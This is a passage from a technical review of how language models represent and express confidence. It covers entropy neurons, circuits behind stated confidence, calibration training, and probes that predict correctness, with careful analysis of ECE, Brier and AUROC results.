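A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have unusually large output weights that hardly favour any token over another. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk if they were useless. They are called "entropy neurons" because earlier researchers suggested that they regulate the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

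They act through layer normalisation, the step just before the model computes its logits. Normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation *s*, so the result always has about the same size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns this vector into one logit per token. Let the neuron add *a* times its direction *w* to the rest of the vector, *u*. Leaving out the subtraction, the logits are

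$$z = \frac{W_U(u + a w)}{s(u + a w)} \approx \frac{W_U u}{s(u + a w)}.$$

The approximation holds because $W_U$ maps *w* almost to zero. A larger activation adds almost nothing to the numerator, but it makes the vector longer, so *s* grows and all the logits shrink by the same factor. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Doubling *s* reduces the logits to 2 and 1 and the probability to 73%. The first token is still the more likely one, as it would be after temperature scaling.

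The matrix that turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits in GPT-2 Small nearly erases about a dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. To check that these neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once with *s* free to respond and once with *s* held at its original value. The two changes differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, only a small part of the effect remained when *s* was fixed. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating neurons of this kind changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

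One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss when the text continued differently. Any component that flattens the probabilities would reduce the loss on confident mistakes and increase it on correct predictions, whether or not it had any information about which predictions were wrong. The neuron may therefore not be responding to the model's own errors, even though it looks that way.

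A second experiment shows that the neuron responds to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated a sequence of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. The model became much more confident in the second half, and the neuron partly offset this increase. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, entropy fell by up to 70%. Three attention heads that detect repetition control the neuron, since disabling all three brought its activation close to its first-half level. So in this case the neuron lowers confidence because the prompt repeats, not because of whether the next word is true.

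Unlike a single fitted temperature, an entropy neuron's activation varies between prompts. It could therefore change how questions rank by the model's confidence, and it would improve the AUROC if it were more active on wrong answers than on equally confident right ones. The experiments measured entropy and loss, so they don't show whether this happens.

Token frequency neurons change the logits directly. When a model has little to go on, a sensible fallback is to predict each token as often as it occurs in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed that Pythia 410M moves towards these overall frequencies as its entropy rises. They represented the frequencies as a direction in the space of logits, with one entry per token,

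$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{mean}(\log p),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's frequency in the training text. They then ablated last-layer neurons as before, but in one version they restored the logits' original component along *v*. For some neurons this cancelled much of the effect, so those neurons work mainly by shifting probability between common and rare tokens.

The most closely studied of these neurons makes common tokens less likely. Because the model already predicts common tokens more often than they occur, this brings its output closer to the overall token frequencies and lowers its confidence. Such a neuron changes each token's logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is, so it too can change confidence without any information about whether an answer is true.

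### Calibration error in the late layers

Layers before the last also change confidence. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tested Microsoft's Phi-2 on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Accuracy was near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, rose quickly, and levelled off at layer 26. The ECE rose until about layer 28, then fell through the final layers while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern.

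Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a confidence correction phase, which may overstate what happens there. The unembedding matrix was trained to decode the final layer, so the overconfidence at layer 28 may partly come from applying that matrix to an intermediate layer. The pattern does show that two readings of the same network can have equal accuracy and very different ECE. Accuracy and ECE don't show whether the later reading is also better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

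They also averaged the changes that the last three layers make to the residual stream and added the resulting direction during a run. This lowered Phi-2's ECE without reducing its accuracy, and a direction computed from humanities questions worked on other subjects. The effect did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. The direction is not confined to the part of the residual stream that entropy neurons use, so it probably reflects a different mechanism.

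In another test, they deleted the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of the directions in the unembedding matrix, and calibration fluctuated without clearly getting worse. This result doesn't count against entropy neurons, because the deletion leaves their mechanism intact. Entropy neurons work by increasing *s*, which the model computes before it applies the matrix, and the directions these neurons write to already had almost no direct effect on the matrix's output.

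### A circuit that raises stated confidence

These studies concern token probabilities, whereas Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for components that raise stated confidence. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions from PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen, which contains questions people had typed into Google. The model answered each question and then, in a separate turn, gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99.

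A number that the model writes is awkward to trace through a network, because it can take a hundred values and changes in jumps. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the model's leaning towards high numbers just before it wrote one:

$$L = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L_0|}\sum_{c \in L_0} z_c.$$

Here *H* contains six high numbers from 70 to 99, $L_0$ contains six low numbers from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number *c*. An intervention that merely damaged the model might lower the logits of high and low numbers together, and taking a difference guards against mistaking this for success.

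To find what drives *L*, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained the model's own wrong answer and the other contained the true answer. Across these pairs, the change in *L* correlated with the change in the confidence number the model wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama, so *L* is a reasonable stand-in for stated confidence.

Swapping the model's wrong answer for the true one raised confidence on some questions, as one would hope, but sharply lowered it on others. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only the questions where confidence fell, which are those where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one.

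They then scored every connection between components. Patching each of the 527,743 connections in Qwen separately would take far too long, so they used an approximation called edge attribution patching. For a connection from component *a* to component *b*, the score is

$$\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\bigr)\cdot \overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{in}_b}}.$$

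The first factor is how much *a*'s output differs between the two prompts. The second is how strongly *L* responds to small changes in *b*'s input, averaged over five points between the two runs. Averaging helps because a component that is already fully active may not respond to a small change at a single point.

The highest scores were concentrated in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, they belonged mostly to MLPs from layer 24 onwards, and eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets. In Llama, several early MLPs also ranked highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect on *L*. Ablation did change *L* for two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and for MLPs from layer 14 onwards. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the confidence question for Qwen, six to eight of the original top ten components stayed in the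 top ten.

The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were tested for sufficiency and necessity. Keeping only these connections restored at least 70% of the difference in *L* between the two prompts. Removing only these connections eliminated between 74% and 79% of *L* in the two models on PopQA and NQOpen, so the rest of the network has only a limited ability to produce high confidence. This is good causal evidence that a small part of the network raises stated confidence.

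Zhao and colleagues conclude that this circuit responds to whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. It also differs from the circuit that retrieves the fact. When they traced both circuits in Qwen on the same questions, the two lists of ten top components overlapped by only 0.18, where 1 means identical lists. They think overconfidence comes from a mechanism that writes high confidence numbers by default and is poorly connected to the computation that determines the answer.

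The choice of questions limits that conclusion. The search used only questions where the true answer lowered confidence, so it was unlikely to find a circuit that tracks the truth. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on the questions where the true answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit. It consisted mostly of attention heads and shared none of the first circuit's top ten components. They present this as a check that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence, but the result is also consistent with the same model having a second mechanism that does respond to correctness.

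### What the intervention did to the scores

Zhao and colleagues next tried to correct overconfidence by changing the top ten components while the model stated its confidence. In mean ablation, they overwrote each component's output with its average over the prompts containing the true answer, taken from the questions where the swap had lowered confidence. In steering, they subtracted α times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. They tested both methods on all questions, including those the model had answered correctly. These are the main results on PopQA:

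| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

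Mean ablation in Llama cut the ECE by 97%, almost to zero. But a constant forecast at the base rate has a Brier score of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, which is 0.160 at a base rate of 20%. If Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly, its corrected confidence was hardly any better than forecaster A at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, and their results tables don't include accuracy. The reliability diagrams for Llama moved much closer to the diagonal, but a model that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence would also be on the diagonal, at a single point. However, the intervention begins only after the model has answered, so accuracy is the same in every row of the table, and so is the uncertainty term of the Brier score. Steering at α = 0.5 had more than three times the ECE of mean ablation,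 yet its Brier score was 0.015 lower. Since its calibration was worse, its lower Brier score almost certainly came from higher resolution, meaning that this milder intervention separated right answers from wrong ones better than mean ablation, which had the best ECE.

The stronger interventions, mean ablation and steering at α = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, also gave almost identical results, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.163 and an ECE of about 0.02 or 0.03. A nearly constant confidence would produce these scores if Llama's accuracy were about 20%. Confidence therefore probably collapsed to the base rate, but the scores don't prove it. If accuracy were 25%, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.188, and the ablated model's confidence would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

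A collapse would not be surprising, because mean ablation gives ten important components the same output for every question, which removes any information they carried about the particular question. The procedure also doesn't target the model's accuracy, so if confidence ends up close to accuracy, that may be partly luck. On MMLU, mean ablation barely changed Llama's ECE, from 0.171 to 0.166.

The last row of the table suggests that Qwen's accuracy is about 17%. A model that gets 17% of its answers right and states zero confidence in all of them has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.170, and Qwen has these same scores after steering at α = 0.8. Strong steering thus seems to have made Qwen state zero confidence in every answer, which still counted as a 65% improvement in ECE.

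At that accuracy, a constant forecast of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.141. Steering at α = 0.5 scored 0.130, so in this case the corrected confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. Its resolution must have been at least 0.02, about a sixth of the maximum possible on these questions. Mean ablation and the five other steering strengths that Zhao and colleagues list all scored worse than the constant forecast. We can't tell from these scores how much resolution Qwen's stated confidence had before the correction, so steering at α = 0.5 may have improved the separation or only preserved it.

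Zhao and colleagues found that moderate steering works best, which they take as a sign that the circuit is only part of a larger system for estimating confidence. Stronger steering might damage other useful parts of that system. Alternatively, their steering direction may be only a rough average of what causes overconfidence on individual questions, so stronger steering adds more error. Either explanation fits the loss of resolution in Llama. When they repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068, so the effect is not limited to the smallest models.

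They do not claim better calibration than simpler methods achieve. Platt scaling, fitted on half of Llama's PopQA answers and tested on the other half, had an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network or improving the ranking of answers by confidence. A low ECE after an intervention is therefore evidence that the components influence the model's stated confidence, but not that this confidence now reflects what the model knows.

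AUROC directly measures how well a confidence signal tracks what a model knows. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses it to compare two signals in four models. AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for recalibrated output probability.

### Training a model to be calibrated

Developers can also change stated confidence by training, which may improve how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, or may only bring average confidence closer to average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and Brier scores alongside ECE to help distinguish these effects. The evidence is mixed, but some methods clearly improve both.

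A common approach uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so on average the best *c* is the true chance of being right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified an obstacle. Before this training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the responses it happens to produce. If the model gives the confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure to change that probability is

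$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and *J* the average over all values. A model that almost never says "20%" will therefore be slow to learn when it should. Their remedy is to train the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence values evenly.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, training on mathematics and averaging the scores over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

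| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward *R* (RLCR) | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| A different confidence reward (C3RL) | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.622 |
| Balanced examples only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
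| Balanced examples, then *R* | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The balanced examples alone nearly halved the ECE on the other questions but lowered the AUROC, and C3RL also lowered both scores on mathematics. Training with *R* improved both scores on both kinds of question. Better accuracy doesn't explain this, because training for right answers alone hardly changed the AUROC. Wang and colleagues also report that the AUROC did not rise during training with *R*, which is hard to reconcile with the gain on the benchmarks.

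Wu and colleagues obtained larger gains with an equivalent reward. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard mathematics problems, it raised the AUROC of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0.715 to 0.902, while training for right answers only raised it to 0.786. They then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training. It answered about 6% of the questions correctly, no more than before, but its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704.

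Mathematics training probably taught the model to use information it already contained, since it could hardly have taught the model which obscure facts it had stored. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers a similar interpretation for Llama-3-8B, where calibration training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. That training appears to have taught the model to express uncertainty that was already spread through the network, while leaving the network's internal organisation largely intact. The existing information might reflect what the model itself knows, or only which questions are hard.

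## Probes that predict whether a model knows the answer, and the circuits behind them

Researchers can look for this information by training a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), is an influential early example. The paper tested four pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, all very weak by today's standards. Later papers still use its two measures, P(True) and P(IK).

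### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) needs no training. The model answers a question, then gets a new prompt containing the question and its answer, with the options (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so it comes from the model's output rather than its activations. Without examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration, but did much less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped.

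P(True) does poorly on newer models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open reasoning models, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.567 over four benchmarks, while treating longer responses as less certain scored 0.686. The models and prompts differ from those used in 2022, so the results aren't directly comparable.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate of whether the model knows the answer, based on the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model for each question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was two-thirds. They added a value head, a small extra output on the network that turns the activation at the question's last token into a probability.

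The original P(IK) method trained the whole network along with the value head, so it is not a linear probe. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict its own accuracy, but the information may not have been present in that form before training. Later papers often use the name for simpler methods. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, P(IK) is a single linear layer trained on a model's hidden states.

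The target can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a question asks for any composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, so it will appear to "know" the answer with probability 0.75.

On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Relevant articles raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and short articles raised it more than long ones. On the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, P(IK) rose as a hint revealed more of the solution. Wrong hints gave lower values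 than correct ones but still partly fooled the classifier, and hints copied from other problems lowered P(IK).

P(IK) therefore depends on more than the wording of the question, which stayed the same throughout. It may still measure how hard a question would be for any model given the same prompt. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, which comparisons between models can test.

P(IK) performed worse on new kinds of task. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model when trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks together. In LAMBADA, the model must supply a missing word in a passage.

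| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained classifier ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave them inaccurate probabilities. On LAMBADA, its probabilities were almost all too low, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Most of the improvement from training on four tasks came from including the test task in the training set. Neither training set included GSM8K, but the broader training still raised the AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752.

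### Tracing the answer and the probe together

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied which parts of a network produce the information that lets a probe predict whether the model will be right. They used eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 32 answers and saved the last layer's output at the question's final token. They then trained a logistic probe on these outputs to predict the fraction of answers that were right. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they left the network itself unchanged.

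The probes were moderately good on TriviaQA, with an ECE between 0.014 and 0.041 and a balanced accuracy between 0.69 and 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so chance is 0.5 no matter how many answers are right.

Teplica and colleagues proposed that the components that answer a question also produce the model's uncertainty about it, and called this the "shared circuits hypothesis". Alternatively, separate components could produce the uncertainty, either by refining signals from the answering components or through their own calculations.

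They tested this with causal tracing on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that they reworded as questions. Each trace has three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model reads a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" The researchers record *m*, the probability of the right answer's first token, and *p*, the probe's output. In the corrupted run, they replace the input vectors for the name with zeros, so the model can't tell whom the question is about. In a restored run, they corrupt the name again, then copy in one activation from the clean run, at one layer and token position ℓ. They repeat this for each location.

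If the hypothesis is right, a restoration should bring back the same proportion of *m* as of *p*:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}(\ell)-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell)-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose corrupting the name lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.1 and *p* from 0.6 to 0.2. A restoration that raises *p* to 0.4, halfway back, should then raise *m* to 0.5.

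Teplica and colleagues scored this prediction by R², the share of the variation in *m* across locations that it explains. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. R² can also be negative here because they did not fit the prediction to the data. In most cases, R² was above 0.6. For 403 of the 414 traces they analysed, the prediction did significantly better than it did with the locations shuffled.

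For the Badawi question, restoring *m* and restoring *p* required almost the same locations in both Gemma 2 9B Instruct and Llama 2 7B. As in other questions, the important locations formed two clusters, one at the name in earlier layers and the other at the last token in later layers.

On the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but pushed the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its value in the corrupted run. The same thing often happened when the answer appeared in the question, so the probe's output does not simply track the right answer's probability. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model has components that suppress the copying of words from the prompt, similar to some that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small. On this explanation, the restored token helps the model identify the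 subject, which raises the probe's output, but it also triggers the suppression of "Google" as an answer.

### Removing components

Teplica and colleagues also replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with zeros. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the change in the probe's average output, using the prediction

$$m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{ablated}}(\ell) \approx |p_{\text{ablated}}(\ell)-p_{\text{clean}}|.$$

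This did better than the same method with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. The reported median R² is 0.33, but the 38 values printed on the charts have a median of about 0.5 and range from −0.81 to 0.93. Six are negative, which can still be better than the result with shuffled layers if that R² is even lower.

In another version, the researchers removed each component with a probability of 20% and used linear regression to estimate how much each one contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. Removing several components at once helps with larger models, which often withstand the loss of a single layer. The two sets of estimates correlated significantly in 31 of 32 combinations, but the squared correlation had a median of only 0.20 and never exceeded 0.53. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the regressions usually explained less than a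 fifth of the variation in accuracy. Even so, these results support the conclusion that accuracy and the probe's output depend on largely the same components less strongly than the tracing results do.

The layer-by-layer test is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. It counts any change in the probe's output, up or down, as a predicted loss of accuracy. Teplica and colleagues chose this because severe damage can raise the probe's output while the answers get worse, but a probe that grew more confident as the model failed would then count in favour of the hypothesis. (In a stricter test, they predicted that accuracy after an ablation would simply equal the probe's average output. This beat the shuffled layers in 27 of 38 cases.)

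The test also uses averages over all questions, so it doesn't require the probe to separate known from unknown answers. On one part of the ARC science questions, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, about what it would get by making the same prediction for every question. Yet this combination of model and dataset had the second-highest R² of the 38, at 0.84. The probe's ranking of the questions may still have contained some information.

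### Limits of tracing a last-layer probe

The tracing test compares individual locations, but it has a related weakness. The probe and the model's output both read the same vector *h*, the last layer's output at the final token:

$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b), \qquad z=W_U\,\text{norm}(h).$$

Here *z* holds the logits, which determine *m*. Restoring *h* itself must fully recover both *p* and *m*, and restoring the last layer at any earlier token can't affect either, so the prediction holds by construction at these locations.

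Elsewhere it could fail, but it often would not, because information about the subject has to travel from the name to the last token before it can affect anything the last layer encodes. A probe for an unrelated property, such as whether the subject is a person or a company, would probably recover at many of the same locations. Tracing such a probe would be a more demanding comparison than shuffling the locations, which destroys the whole pattern of early layers at the name and late layers at the last token. Teplica and colleagues themselves call their formal test somewhat weak.

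These results fit at least two explanations. The probe may detect a by-product of retrieval, such as how strongly one answer stands out, and the model may have no dedicated uncertainty signal. Or the model may compute a dedicated signal from the retrieved answer, and the probe may detect that. Damaging retrieval would affect the probe's output in either case. An experimenter could distinguish the two by looking for a component whose removal changes the probe's output but not the answer.

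The results are evidence against an uncertainty signal that takes an entirely different route through the network from the answer. But answer information and uncertainty information often reached the last token through attention heads in different layers. Teplica and colleagues consider these differences small and conclude that the probe uses the answering components directly, though the differences could also mean that some of the components are separate.

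The choice of questions also limits the findings. Teplica and colleagues sampled 100 questions for each model but traced only those where the right answer had a clean probability above 0.05, since otherwise there is almost no *m* to restore. This left 414 of a possible 800 traces and excluded the questions where the model was confidently wrong, such as one where a model named the wrong instrument for Terence Blanchard. They suggest that in some such cases the probe may be following the path of the model's own wrong answer. If so, it measures how strongly the model retrieves an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Tracing the model's preferred answer instead of the right one would make it possible to test the excluded questions, which matter most for detecting errors.

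Teplica and colleagues caution that removing an early or late MLP layer can damage the model's ability to write coherent text. Tracing can also miss information that travels along several paths. For example, restoring any one token of "Google Street View" had little effect on the model. They also say that the results could have other explanations, and recommend repeating the analysis with stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues later got a different result for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, finding little overlap between the components that raise it and those that retrieve the answer. The two findings can both be right, because a probe trained from outside may not read the signal that the model uses when it writes a confidence. The SCIURus interventions measure how changes to the network affect the probe. They don't test how changing the information the probe reads would affect the model,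 so they leave open whether the model uses that information.

### Probes on new tasks

Probes trained on trivia work on some other tasks, and newer models show much the same pattern as Anthropic's did in 2022. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without changing the network, they took the average activation at the end of questions the model went on to answer correctly, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and scored new questions by their position along the resulting direction. A direction computed from 2,560 trivia questions performed as well as one computed from all 48,540.

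| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia direction, six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

A classifier using only the question text was slightly better on trivia for most models, but usually transferred worse. So the direction captures more than which TriviaQA topics a model does well on.

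The direction trained on trivia transferred well to simple arithmetic but badly to GSM8K, as with P(IK). One possible reason is that success on GSM8K depends on steps the model hasn't yet worked out when the probe reads its activations. But directions trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems that the trivia direction doesn't capture.

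Probes trained on narrower datasets transfer less well. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes that learned to separate correct answers from misconceptions in TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Probes trained on those sets usually did much better. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Reversing the sign of the probe that scored 0.18 would raise its AUROC to 0.82, but a user would need labelled answers from the new task to know to do this.

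### One uncertainty direction or several

These failures may mean that a model has no single representation of confidence. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 question sets in nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on their own set, but many were close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to each other. The exceptions were among related tasks. A probe trained on one of the three sets of math word problems often worked on the other two, and the sets that test factual recall also shared information. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct types of uncertainty.

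Cohen and colleagues found that probes transferred better between question sets in models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and that model size made little difference. But Kadavath and colleagues found that transfer improved with size up to 52 billion parameters, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent transfer in their 70-billion-parameter model, so Cohen and colleagues may have tested too narrow a range of sizes to see an effect. Cohen and colleagues also report no error bars.

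Orthogonal probes don't necessarily mean separate kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the activations contain one common confidence signal along a direction *c*, and each question set also has its own cue *d*, such as a topic the model happens to know well. If these are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each probe gives its own cue *k* times the weight of the common signal, then

$$w_1=c+k\,d_1, \qquad w_2=c+k\,d_2, \qquad \cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

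With *k* = 3 the cosine is 0.1, so the probes look nearly orthogonal even though both include *c*. Each probe would also transfer poorly, because its own cue would outweigh the common signal on the other question set. The HaluEval result is another reason for caution about cosines. The direction trained on HaluEval was nearly orthogonal to the TruthfulQA one, with an absolute cosine of 0.08, yet some of the TruthfulQA probes' scores on HaluEval were far from chance.

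If a common signal exists, training on several question sets at once should help a probe find it, because only the common part is useful on all of them. The evidence is mixed. Broader training improved P(IK) on GSM8K. *The Confidence Manifold* reports gains from joint training, but only 0.3 to 5.2 percentage points for the GPT-2 models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that mixing more tasks did not solve the transfer problem, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were already aligned. It counts directions with a cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, a much looser standard than the near-zero values in Llama-3.1-8B.

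Braun and colleagues build directions from the model's own vocabulary, without training on a particular question set. They contrast words that express doubt with words that express certainty, for four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. A score from these directions, read when the model finishes reasoning, had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in the three models when they compared only responses of similar length. Adding one of the directions to the residual stream could make a model hesitate on simple questions. This suggests that part of the signal is common to different tasks. The method makes the directions orthogonal, so the results aren't evidence that the four categories are independent inside the model.

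So a probe's direction is best described by the task it was trained on, unless tests on other tasks show that it is more general. This also applies to the shared-circuits result. Teplica and colleagues used a probe trained on TriviaQA for their tracing on CounterFact questions, which is reasonable because such probes transfer well between factual tasks. But their tracing shows which components contribute to one trivia-trained direction during factual recall, and a direction trained on GSM8K might depend on different components.

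## Whether a model's internal signal reflects its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A probe that predicts a model's errors well may only be detecting questions that are hard for most models. In Qwen2.5, simple word counts matched or beat many early-layer probes.

Researchers separate self-knowledge from difficulty using the idea of privileged access, borrowed from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know directly whether you are hungry, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you tell them. A model has privileged access to its own correctness if its activations contain information that an outside observer can't obtain about which answers it will get right.

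The tests therefore compare a predictor that uses the model's internal states with an external predictor that uses only the question or a different model's internal states. If the external predictor does equally well, the first predictor's success is not evidence of self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule out self-knowledge either. A model's internal states might encode that it knows little chemistry, and an external predictor could learn the same thing from the model's past results on chemistry questions.

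### What the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's activations. The other used only vectors from a separate sentence encoder, which capture a question's topic and form. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts, but the classifier trained on its vectors achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

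It could do this because the questions contain shortcuts. Llama was better at some subjects than others, and a model can guess correctly on a yes-or-no question half the time. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts. They dropped the HotpotQA questions with only two possible answers and tested the ParaRel classifiers on subject areas absent from training.

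| Questions | AUROC, encoder | AUROC, Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |

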